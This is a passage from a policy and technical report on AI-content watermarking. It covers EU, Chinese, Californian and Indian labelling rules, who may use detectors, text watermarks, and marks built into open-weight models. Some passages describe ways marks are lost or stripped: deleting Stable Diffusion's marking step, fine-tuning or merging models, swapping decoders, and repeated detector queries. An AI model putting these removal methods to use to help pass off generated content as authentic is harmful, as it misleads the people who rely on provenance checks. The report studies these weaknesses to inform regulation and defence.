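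The list for providers doesn't include SpaceXAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Adobe, Amazon or Apple. These companies still have to obey Article 50(2) wherever it applies to them, and several already mark their output or support marking standards. For example, Adobe and Amazon belong to the coalition behind C2PA, and ByteDance has its own watermark. We can therefore infer little from a missing signature except that the company has not committed itself.

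### China, California and India

The table compares the EU's rules with three others.

| Place | Who must mark | Is removing or forging a mark itself banned? | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems | No, but the Code's signatories must prohibit removal of metadata | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Old and new systems covered since 2 December 2026 |
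| China | AI services, with further labels added by platforms | Yes, both, if done maliciously; so is supplying the tools | Depends on which other law the act breaks | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| California | Providers with more than a million monthly users | No general ban, but large platforms face limits from 2027 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Start date for providers was 2 August 2026 |
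| India | Online services that let people make synthetic images, audio or video | Services must not let users remove marks; no separate offence of forgery | Loss of legal protection for what users post | In force since 20 February 2026 |

In China, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content and a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, together require a visible or audible label on content that could confuse people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label records that AI made the content, which service produced it and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. For pictures, the standard requires the characters in the visible label to be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side in height, which is 54 pixels on a picture of 1,920 by 1,080.

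Chinese platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. These three grades show uncertainty better than the two answers on Google's detector site.

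China also goes furthest in banning removal. Its measures forbid anyone, including private individuals, from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or giving others the means to do so. This is the closest of the four to counterfeiting law, which likewise covers forgers, forgeries and the tools used to make them. The measures set no penalty of their own and leave punishment to existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and public order. Chinese regulators have deleted posts and penalised accounts in campaigns against unlabelled AI content.

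California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Large providers must embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip origin data that meets common standards, and the duty for camera and phone makers begins in 2028.

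The fine looks small beside Europe's. At $5,000 a day, a provider that ignored a single duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which would hurt a start-up but be negligible for a company like Google. The act also requires a provider that licenses its system to another company to make that company keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the company has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

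India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them visibly and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. They must not let users suppress or remove the label or the metadata. Large social networks must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A service that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what its users post. That liability has no upper limit, but the service faces it only if someone brings a case over the content itself.

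Only China outright prohibits forging a mark. In the other three places, a politician who put an AI watermark on a genuine but embarrassing photograph would not break the marking rules. A court might find defamation or fraud, depending on what the politician then said about the photographer.

### The toolmaker and the deceiver

Counterfeiting law and AI marking law mostly punish different people. A person who prints fake euros or knowingly spends them risks years in prison, but the company that made the printer has committed no crime. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the AI provider, whose role is similar to the printer maker's, risks a fine from a regulator rather than a criminal trial.

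A person who deceives others with an AI picture may have no duty under the AI Act. The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI content that depicts people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. But it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission's examples include people who post deepfakes on social media. Someone who fabricated a picture of a senator in hospital as a prank could post it in Europe without a label, but would lose the exemption by regularly making money from such posts. Other laws against fraud, defamation or election interference still apply.

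A closer precedent for Article 50(2) is the law on banknote detection that the European Central Bank wanted in 2004, which seems never to have been passed. The main manufacturers were already cooperating voluntarily at the time. Large AI companies had also begun to mark images before they were required to, but lawmakers still made marking a legal duty. One justification is that AI images have no equivalent of the paper and hologram that banknote counterfeiters still had to imitate.

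Lawmakers have a good reason not to copy counterfeiting law in full. A counterfeit note has no lawful use as money, so a ban on making and passing counterfeits barely burdens honest people. Unmarked content, however, is usually lawful and often valuable. A law that punished people for sharing it would apply to nearly every photograph ever taken, AI pictures from before August 2026 and text that a person wrote without help.

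It is easier to ban particular kinds of AI content, whether marked or not. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban that began on 2 December on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for missing marks. A provider can't avoid the ban by adding a watermark, because the picture harms the victim even if everyone knows it is fake.

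Copyright law has an offence similar to removing an AI mark. In the United States, it is illegal to knowingly remove copyright information from a work to conceal an infringement, and anyone who does this wilfully for profit can go to prison for up to five years. The offence generally wouldn't cover a hoaxer who removes an AI mark, because the mark generally isn't copyright information and the hoaxer usually has no infringement to conceal. But a ban on removing AI marks could likewise depend on intent, which would spare people who lose a mark by accident or remove it for a harmless reason.

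### What someone gains by removing a mark

The formula for a counterfeiter's expected gain, pV − c − qF, also applies to a hoaxer if p is the chance that people believe the hoaxer's picture. Suppose a believed picture is worth €1,000 to the hoaxer. People believe it 50% of the time if it carries a mark that fact-checkers can find, and 70% of the time if it doesn't. Removing the mark costs €5 in time, and setting up a generator that applies no mark costs €10. A new law punishes removal, with an expected penalty of qF.

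| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Leave the mark | 0.5 × €1,000 = €500 |
| Remove the mark | 0.7 × €1,000 − €5 − qF = €695 − qF |
| Use a generator without marks | 0.7 × €1,000 − €10 = €690 |

Without the new law, the hoaxer removes the mark and earns €695. If authorities catch one remover in 100 and fine each of them €5,000, the expected fine, qF, is €50 and removal earns only €645. The hoaxer then switches to the unmarked generator and earns €690, so the law costs the hoaxer €5. A fine ten times as high would cost the hoaxer no more. A heavier penalty has more effect with banknotes because a counterfeiter has no legal way to obtain an unmarked €20 note that shops will accept.

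A ban on removal is more effective if unmarked generators make worse pictures. If people believed those generators' output only 55% of the time, the third choice would earn €540, and removal would remain the most profitable option until qF exceeded €155. With a penalty of €5,000, the police would have to catch at least one remover in 32. That rate seems optimistic, since the absence of a mark doesn't show that a picture ever had one. A provider with a database of fingerprints could supply the missing evidence.

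Sellers of removal tools are easier to deter. They need payment accounts and advertising, which investigators can trace. If a website charges 50,000 customers €2 each, its owner earns €100,000, and a one-in-five chance of losing €600,000 would make the business unprofitable. The same penalty wouldn't deter a programmer who gives the tool away anonymously.

Penalties for the deception itself apply whichever generator the hoaxer uses. In the first example, a punishment worth €50,000 would make every option unprofitable if at least one hoaxer in 72 received it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a mark once existed, but they would have to prove that the hoaxer meant to deceive and broke a law by doing so. Fraudsters commonly break the law this way, but posting a misleading picture of a politician is often legal, and many people would object to outlawing it.

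### Satire, anonymity and the right to remove

The main free-speech objection is that governments shouldn't force people to attach statements to their own work, especially jokes. In October 2024, a federal judge in Kohls v. Bonta blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. The law required parodies to carry a label in letters so large that they would have filled the whole screen in the plaintiff's video.

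Article 50(2) largely avoids this problem because its marks are invisible. Deployers have the duty to display a label, but for evidently artistic or satirical works they only have to disclose the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For other deepfakes, the Code offers an icon with the letters "AI". Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that versions with an added word such as "modified" did better in user tests.

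An invisible mark can still lead to a visible label, because a platform that detects the watermark may display a warning over a cartoon even if the cartoonist objects. People tend to trust labelled content less, even when it is true, so the label can damage honest work. The Commission's guidelines say that a mark shouldn't influence decisions about whether content is illegal. A platform that receives a complaint about an AI-made caricature is supposed to judge it by the same rules as a drawing.

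Privacy is the harder issue. In comments on the second draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human-rights abuses on video, objected that the measure on signed metadata had no privacy safeguard. It argued that general data-protection law wasn't enough, because experts disagree about what counts as personal data in the metadata, so companies would handle it differently.

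The final Code addresses part of this objection. It encourages companies to record details beyond the use of AI, such as the name of the system, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to include personal details, the Code recommends putting them in a separate field. The Commission adds that marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator to mark content. A printer's tracking dots, which record a serial number, would probably not meet that standard.

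A mark that doesn't name anyone can still help identify someone. The Code requires a timestamp on the signed metadata, and California requires a time and a unique identifier. If a generator makes ten million pictures a day, a timestamp accurate to the second narrows the search to about 116 of them. A provider that has kept its users' output could then look through those pictures to find the account. The Code therefore directs signatories that log output to give users control over what is kept, and to delete it once it has served its purpose. In China, by contrast, a user can ask for content without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

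A dissident who makes an AI caricature of a minister may be safest stripping the metadata before posting it, but the Code requires the provider's terms to forbid this. It allows exceptions for legitimate purposes, such as security audits and research. Personal safety isn't one of the examples, but the list is open-ended, so a sympathetic provider could add it.

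## Who may use AI watermark detectors

EU law requires AI providers to give people a way to detect their marks. Before that duty took effect in August 2026, each company decided who could use its detector, and both OpenAI and Google began with small groups of testers.

### From waiting list to public website

In May 2024 OpenAI offered outsiders an early image detector, which looked for traces of AI generation rather than a watermark. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) presented it as a tool for researchers. The first group invited to apply included research labs and "research-oriented journalism nonprofits", a description a local newspaper is unlikely to fit.

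Google launched the SynthID Detector a year later. Kohli (2025) announced in *SynthID Detector* that early testers would get access first and that journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. The site could highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark, which would help an editor tell whether AI had retouched only the sky in a picture or generated the whole scene.

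Everyone else had to wait another six months for any kind of check, until November 2025, when Google began letting anyone upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Gemini looks for the watermark but also uses its own reasoning, so a reply can mix a measurement with a guess. Gemini gave The Intercept contradictory answers about one White House image. Google later added video and audio, brought the checks to Search and Chrome, and opened the dedicated site to everyone in October 2026, almost 17 months after its launch. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists images, video and audio for this public site, but not text, which the 2025 portal was supposed to accept.

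OpenAI moved faster once it had adopted SynthID. In May 2026 it began adding the watermark to its images and previewed a public checking page, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In July it extended both to audio. It also released an API that lets other companies' programs send files to the detector automatically.

These checks are free, but OpenAI limits how many each user can make. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for higher limits, though approval isn't guaranteed. Companies that want to detect fraud can't apply, but they might be able to use a detection service that Google has previewed to partners such as Canva and Shutterstock. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* mentions detecting insurance fraud as one of the service's intended uses.

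The table shows who can check what. The Meta and ByteDance entries come from a survey of detectors that the EBU (2026) published after the summer, and the Anthropic entry comes from an August article in Information Age.

| Marked content | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Images, video and audio from Google and its SynthID partners | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
| Images and audio from OpenAI | Anyone, within limits |
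| ChatGPT text in the EU | Research and academic institutions that OpenAI approves |
| Text from Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic was still working on access for users and third parties |
| Images, video and audio from Meta | Anyone, in a preview version |
| Images and video from ByteDance's tools, such as TikTok and CapCut | Anyone, in a preview version |

### Text that its readers can't check

OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU. Business customers who use its models through the API can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world.

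OpenAI calls its method textGrain. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large". The program prepares two adjusted sets of odds, 70 to 30 for "big" and 70 to 30 for "large", and uses the secret key to select one. The two sets average out to 50 to 50, so over many such choices neither word appears more often. But a detector with the key can work out which word was favoured each time, and that word appears about 70% of the time instead of half.

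Text watermark detection is much weaker than image watermark detection. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, which is ten times the false positive rate in Google's image tests. In another test, covering all 24 official EU languages, OpenAI's detection rate ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the weaker languages.

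Suppose a school uses this detector on 1,000 homework answers of about 200 tokens each. Students wrote 900 of them without help and copied 100 from ChatGPT, changing a quarter of the words in half of the copied answers. The detector would catch about 48 of the copied answers and wrongly flag nine honest ones, so about one accusation in six would be false. Students who changed words would be more likely to escape detection than those who copied without changes.

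OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says access to this check "starts with researchers". Research, academic and similar institutions can apply if they study where text comes from, how reliable detection is or how people understand the results. All other applications are out of scope, so teachers and newspapers can't run the check at present.

OpenAI has at least not chosen only friendly examiners. Its first partners include John Thickstun, who co-wrote *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, who worked with Gloaguen on ways to expose text watermarks without a detector.

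Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but this doesn't give them access to the detector, so they can't check whether a particular text carries the mark. If EU law treats such a company as a provider, the company has to offer people a means of detection, and it would have to rely on a detector that most of its users can't access.

### What the EU Code promises

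The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the general public access to detectors for any images, video and audio that the public may see. A signatory can restrict access only when it has effective safeguards that keep the content within a limited group, such as the staff who use a professional tool.

Detection must also be free. If a detector is expensive to run, a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes a very large number of requests. But no signatory may charge or limit regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil-society groups, however many files they check.

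The exception is text detectors, which a company may close to the public because their results can be misleading. The company must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the Code's list of experts again includes the media, fact-checkers and civil-society groups. It must lift the restriction once better detectors become the state of the art.

OpenAI signed the Code and says its policy is consistent with it. But its published criteria for the text detector leave out newsrooms and fact-checkers, whom the Code names. Its limits on image checks also seem to conflict with the promise of unlimited use for these groups, because a newsroom has to apply for a higher limit and OpenAI can refuse. Google's daily limits may also conflict with that promise, unless fact-checkers have a separate arrangement. These problems may be temporary, since systems already on the market had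 until 2 December to comply and OpenAI expects its approach to evolve.

Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of each result, with the file's hash, the time and the name of the detector. They could use this copy as evidence in a dispute. For example, the politicians whose images Google's detector flagged could have used signed results to prove what the detector reported before Google updated it.

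Companies must delete uploaded files immediately after the check. This protects a journalist who uploads a confidential picture, but it also makes attacks harder to notice. Someone who submits 200 slightly different versions of one picture is probably trying to remove the watermark, and the easiest way to spot this is to compare the uploads. The Code lets companies keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. The second draft expressly allowed them to keep a privacy-preserving fingerprint of each upload, which would have been more useful for spotting such attacks.

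The Code also covers detectors that a company wants to retire. A replacement has to work at least as well and recognise the old marks. A company that shuts down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities in confidence, so that they can still check its old output.

### Finding the right detector

Even when every detector is open, an editor with an unfamiliar picture doesn't know which one to use. The IPTC (2026) notes that people currently have to check each watermarking system in turn. T. J. Thomson, a media researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age that checking would remain "a piecemeal and fraught activity" until detectors worked across platforms.

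Trying them all takes time and also produces more false alarms. If an editor runs an unmarked picture through 20 independent detectors, each with false positive rate f, the chance that at least one flags it is

1 − (1 − f)²⁰

With a rate of 0.1%, this is about 2%. With 1%, it is about 18%.

By 2 February 2027, signatories have to offer at least one of four solutions:

- A standard API can send each file to the relevant detectors and return their answers in a common format.
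- A *signpost*, a mark in the content that anyone can read, can tell people which detector to use.
- A group of companies can run a shared detector, provided that any other signatory can join.
- A company can use some other method that works about as well.

The SynthID Detector resembles a shared detector because it covers several companies. But Google runs it and has announced the partners, and a shared detector would have to be a joint project open to every signatory.

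An API saves the editor time but may not reduce false alarms, because it may still have to send a picture to every detector. A signpost can reduce them, because the editor needs to run only one detector. But if someone replaces a signpost to Google with one to Meta, Meta's detector will find nothing, and a hurried editor may not try Google's.

The signpost is a reduced version of an earlier proposal. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) proposed that every marked image, video and audio file carry two watermarks. One would be robust, and the provider could keep its workings secret. The other would be a public watermark that anyone could read, containing the name of the detector to use and a reference number for the file's metadata.

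A check would have gone like this:

1. A program on the editor's own computer reads the public watermark.
2. It uses the reference number to retrieve the signed metadata, even if a screenshot has stripped this from the file.
3. It sends the picture to the named provider's detector, which looks for the robust watermark.

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that the public watermark would have no security guarantees, and they exempted it from the requirement to withstand attacks. This was reasonable, because anyone who can read the watermark can probably also remove or copy it, much as anyone can draw the EURion rings. The public watermark would only have directed people to the evidence, which the robust watermark would have supplied.

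According to Freshfields, the final Code softened this requirement into one of the four options. One likely concern was that two marks in the same picture might interfere with each other, since the Code requires that an interoperability solution not weaken the other watermarks in a file. The compromise is easier for companies but worse for editors. If Google chooses an API, Meta a signpost and a third company a shared detector, people will still need a program that can handle all three.

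### The argument over restriction

In their 2021 paper *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya described the basic problem that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. They consulted people from universities, technology companies, the media and civil society, and concluded that no single approach was best.

Restricting access to watermark detectors slows attacks that need thousands of detector results, but since November 2025 a hoaxer has been able to check a single finished picture in Gemini. Thorough rewriting removes a text watermark whether or not detectors are restricted, so the better reason to restrict text detectors is the risk to people like the nine honest students.

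Even if only experts have full access to a detector, attackers can get in through the experts' accounts. Suppose a company approves 5,000 newsrooms and other organisations with ten users each, and attackers gain control of one account in 10,000 every year. On average, they would gain five accounts a year, and under the Code these accounts would have no limit on requests. The company could close an account with suspicious activity, but a fact-checker's uploads in the week before an election might look much like an attack.

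Restricting access often excludes the people with the fewest alternatives. A national broadcaster has staff who can fill in applications and its own forensic specialists. A two-person newsroom or a freelancer may struggle to prove that they count as "media", and the Code lets companies decide how to verify this. The Code also covers only detectors available in the EU, so a fact-checker in Nairobi has no claim under it and depends on each company's goodwill.

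Restricting access to detectors also makes the provider the judge of its own content. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that only the company with the key can test a text, and nobody can confirm the result independently. Suppose a newspaper accuses a candidate of publishing a speech written by ChatGPT. Neither can run the detector. OpenAI could settle the matter, but it might not want to get involved in an election, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer if the speech contained an invented quotation. Researchers OpenAI has approved could run the test, but only with the detector it gave them.

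Companies could make their detectors easier to trust without opening them. Commenting on the Code's second draft, WITNESS proposed that signatories publish summaries of their testing and monitoring results and, where full publication wasn't possible, let anyone request the documents without giving a reason, subject to trade secrets. WITNESS argued that companies owe the public this openness because following the Code gives them an advantage with regulators. Under the final Code, only authorities can get the documents, and they must ask for them and have a reason.

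The WITNESS proposal would bring AI detectors somewhat closer to banknote machines. The ECB's published test results let a shopkeeper choose a good device without knowing how it works. But the ECB tests machines made by other companies, while an AI provider that published its results would be testing its own detector.

### A watermark held in reserve

An AI company could imitate the banknote features that central banks keep for themselves by adding a second, secret watermark with its own key and never telling outsiders whether it is present. A hoaxer could use the public detector to confirm that the ordinary watermark was gone, but wouldn't know whether the secret one remained.

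No AI provider or authority seems to have announced such a mark. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the mark would work best if nobody suspected it. But central banks openly acknowledge that their banknotes have secret features, so a provider or authority could also disclose that a mark exists while keeping its details secret.

A few documented arrangements come close to giving authorities alone a detector for a secret watermark. If a detector's maker goes out of business, authorities can obtain a detector that nobody else has, but it would detect an old public mark, not a secret one. Bontcheva and colleagues wanted authorities to have access to "legal-grade detectors", a term that the second draft of the Code didn't define. It could have meant a more sensitive detector, or one with error rates documented well enough for a court. The final Code drops the phrase and promises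 authorities access to the companies' marking and detection systems.

The nearest working equivalent may be a provider's database of fingerprints, which can sometimes identify a picture after someone has removed all its marks. A hoaxer can't study the database by examining the picture.

Beyond this, the benefits and drawbacks of a reserve watermark are speculative. Its best use would probably be to measure how often people remove the public mark. If a company found its secret mark on 1,000 pictures online and the public mark was missing from 150 of them, it would know that at least some people were removing or damaging the public mark. Timmermans suggested a similar check for central banks. The company's figure would be too low, because some attacks destroy both marks. The company would also have to find pictures to check, because AI pictures don't return to the company that made them the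 way worn banknotes return to the central bank.

Adding a second, private mark also makes the public detector worse, because the two marks must share the amount of change that a picture can hide. If the total change has size Δ and the company divides it equally between two marks that don't overlap, each has size Δ/√2. In the earlier example, where the mark was five times as large as the noise, a perfect detector for either mark could then find only about 67% of marked pictures, down from 97% with a single mark.

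The Code would give companies little reason to add a reserve mark, though it wouldn't clearly forbid one. Signatories have to provide a detector for every marking technique they use to comply, so a mark that only the company can read wouldn't count.

A reserve mark would also be hard to use against anyone. A central bank can reject a note because of a feature it refuses to describe, since it issued the genuine notes and has the legal authority to identify them. If an AI company declared a politician's photograph fake based on a secret watermark, the politician could reasonably ask why anyone should believe the company.

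## Generators with open weights

A company that generates pictures on its own servers can mark them however it likes before anyone sees them. Once it publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers. The output then carries a mark only if the downloaded files add one and the user doesn't disable that step.

### Three ways to end up without a mark

Some developers never include a mark. Users of their models have nothing to remove, so a ban on removal doesn't affect them.

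Other developers supply marking as a separate step. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers released its weights in August 2022. The program that came with the weights generated a picture and then wrote an invisible watermark into the finished pixels. The weights did not produce the watermark, so any other program that loaded them could generate unmarked pictures. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, point out that users can bypass a separate step by deleting one line of code. Some users may not know that their pictures are unmarked, because the author of the program they use left the step out.

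A developer can also build the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked output whatever program runs it. Users often train a model further for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it to write better German, and they can weaken the mark without meaning to.

Most recent research is about marks in weights, because they are the only kind that a user can't simply leave out.

### A mark inside an image generator

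Many image generators work in two stages. A large network produces a compressed description of a picture, and a smaller one, the picture decoder, turns this into pixels. A 2023 method called Stable Signature puts the mark in the picture decoder:

1. Engineers train one network to add a hidden message to pictures and another, the extractor, to read it.
2. They discard the first network, choose a fixed message and train the picture decoder further. The training program penalises the decoder if the extractor can't read the message in its pictures, or if the pictures differ too much from those of the original decoder.
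3. They publish the retrained decoder with the rest of the model and keep the extractor.

Every picture from this decoder then carries the same message. The message can identify the model but not the user, which avoids the privacy objection to printers' tracking dots.

Rebuffi and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, improved on this by keeping the network that adds the message and training the picture decoder to imitate its marked pictures. After they cropped and compressed the pictures and changed their brightness, the extractor read 91% of the bits in a 64-bit message correctly, compared with 78% for the best version of Stable Signature they tried and 50% for guessing. The mark slightly worsened a standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, from 10.66 to 11.48.

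They also put the mark in the large network instead of the picture decoder, which made the pictures slightly better but the mark slightly less robust. If an unmarked version of the decoder is already public, a user can remove a mark in the decoder by swapping that version in. A mark in the large network survives the swap but fades with further training.

To measure the fading, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a marked model on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of subject, much as a user might teach a model to draw their dog. The extractor read almost all the bits correctly before this training, 82% after a gentle version of it, and 70% after a more aggressive one. For a second type of model, the figures after training were 76% and 65%.

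These percentages can be misleading, because a detector doesn't need every bit. If an unmarked picture matches each bit by chance half the time, a detector that required 45 of the 64 bits to match would have a false positive rate below 0.1%. If errors are independent, it would still find the mark in over 99% of marked pictures when the extractor reads 82% of bits correctly, in about half at 70%, and in little more than a fifth at 65%.

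### A mark inside a language model

Developers can build a watermark into a language model by *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is the original model with an ordinary watermark program attached, such as the one that favours green words. The student starts as a copy of the original without that program. Suppose the original is equally likely to write "big" or "large" in some sentence, and the watermark program changes the odds to 65 to 35. Training adjusts the student's weights until it gives roughly those odds by itself. After enough examples, the student favours green words, and the usual detector can find them.

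Engineers can also edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps those numbers as a secret key. The detector calculates how a slight change in each of those weights would affect the probability of a given text. If the changes that make the text more probable correlate with the secret numbers, the text probably came from the marked model.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the last layer, which gives each possible next word its score. They prepare a fixed set of green lists and change the layer so that the meaning of the preceding text determines which lists apply. A paraphrase with the same meaning should then use much the same lists, so the mark has a better chance of surviving it. To check a text of T words or word parts, the detector compares the marked model with the original:

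score = (1/T) × Σ ln(probability in the marked model / probability in the original)

A word with a probability of 10% in the original model adds 0.18 to the sum if its probability in the marked model is 12%, and subtracts 0.22 if it is 8%. The marked model produces words that raise the sum more often than the original would, so its texts have higher scores on average. In tests on two models, the detector found at least 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

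The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both the original and the marked weights could subtract one from the other and find the mark. The method therefore can't protect a model that has already been released unmarked. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular open models, but only as demonstrations, since people can still download the originals. The detector's key and code also have to stay on the developer's servers, so the developer decides who may use the detector even though the generator is open.

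Watermarks in a model's weights used to reduce the quality of its text noticeably. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with distillation, doubling the strength of the green-word preference made marked text much easier to detect but raised its perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural writing. The paper's own method trains the detector together with the model, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned. It found 92% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, with perplexity 20.5% lower on average than with the strongest earlier method. *MarkTune* (2025) reports quality and detectability close to those of watermarks that a provider adds during generation.

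### What survives after release

Durability is a bigger problem than quality. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) watermarked a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights and altered it in ways that users commonly do. They generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each altered version. The table shows how many of these texts their detectors flagged at a false positive rate of 5%.

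| What happened to the model | Distilled green-word mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of training on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 22% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of training on mathematics | 55% | 66% |

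*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and *pruning* sets some weights to zero. Both are designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, so they also preserve the mark. *Merging* blends the weights of two models. Further training, or *fine-tuning*, on ordinary text works against the mark because it teaches the model to choose words in the ordinary way again. Xue and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning a marked model on marked text instead, and the mark survived.

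With only 100 texts per test, some of these percentages could be off by about ten points, but the pattern is clear. The fine-tuned models in the table had all their weights changed. LoRA, a method that takes less compute and makes a small adjustment on top of the existing weights, weakened the mark less. After 2,500 steps of LoRA training on web text, the detector still found 52% of texts with the distilled mark.

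Later methods are more durable, but fine-tuning still weakens them badly. At the same false positive rate of 5%, the method from Xue and colleagues detected the watermark in 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier method detected it in 48% and 23%.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) included merging in the training. At each step, they temporarily blended the model with its unmarked original, in random proportions, and trained the model so that the blend also produced marked text. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. This matters because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. But fine-tuning without merging still cut detection from about 98% to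 between 15% and 25% in the subject used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% in other subjects.

In an independent test of OpenStamp, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*) found that the watermark survived quantization and pruning well, with detection rates of 86% to 95%. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, the rate fell to 29% on one model and 12% on the other. The texts were only 64 tokens long, and detection would probably have been better on longer ones. They also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector could miss. This limit was 100% in all their tests, so it did not guarantee that the detector would find any marked texts.

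Marking a model more thoroughly helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In an experiment with a small, old type of model, Gloaguen and colleagues used about nine billion tokens for distillation instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 91% of texts instead of 66%. The gain was smaller after fine-tuning on web text, from 73% to 84%. The researchers warn that doing this with a large modern model would be expensive.

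A faded mark can still be useful against someone who posts a lot. Suppose an account publishes 50 texts from a model whose mark the detector finds only 12% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag six of them on average. It would flag four or more texts about 85% of the time for this account, but only about once in 600 cases for an honest account with 50 texts. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they may not be. Bakshi and colleagues note that typical scores for unmarked text depend on its source, so one honest person's style could trigger several false alarms. A mark this weak might help an investigator find a network of fake accounts, but it is useless for judging a single essay.

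### How many open models carry marks

Researchers added the marks to the models in these experiments. It is much harder to establish which of the leading open models carry marks. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 image-generation systems, including closed services and open models running on Hugging Face, and found adequate marking in 38%. The figure predates the EU's marking duty, and the share among the companies' own services has probably risen since. No comparable count of open video, voice and text models seems to exist.

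According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), Meta put invisible watermarks and metadata in photorealistic pictures from its Meta AI assistant. Its open Llama 4 models did not generate pictures, so there were none to mark.

Open models are good enough for the gap to matter. Scharff and colleagues describe their performance as near the state of the art. Several companies now offer competing open image models. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana* reports the company's own comparison of open text-to-image models, in which FLUX.2 [dev] won 66.6% of its match-ups, compared with 51.3% for Qwen-Image and 48.1% for Hunyuan Image 3.0. These figures don't show how far any of the three is from the best closed generators, but they do suggest that a hoaxer who wanted to avoid the watermark in one open model would have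 others to choose from.

The share of models that carry watermarks is therefore a poor guide to what a determined hoaxer can do. If nine of the ten best open image generators carried durable watermarks, a hoaxer could still use the tenth, or any unmarked model that people had already downloaded. The share matters more for people who use whatever program they happen to have.

Nobody seems to know how much deceptive content comes from open models. An unmarked fake doesn't show which generator made it.

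### From a duty on developers to a duty on systems

The EU's Code of Practice originally addressed open-weight developers directly. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that signatories who release open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, a method it called "structural marking". Signatories would also have had to mark their models' output and provide a detector before putting a model on the market. Anyone who built an app on an open model would then have inherited a working mark.

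The same draft's glossary describes the security of such marks as "inherently limited" because the developer ships the key with the model, at least implicitly. The weights contain whatever produces the mark, so a user with enough skill can study it.

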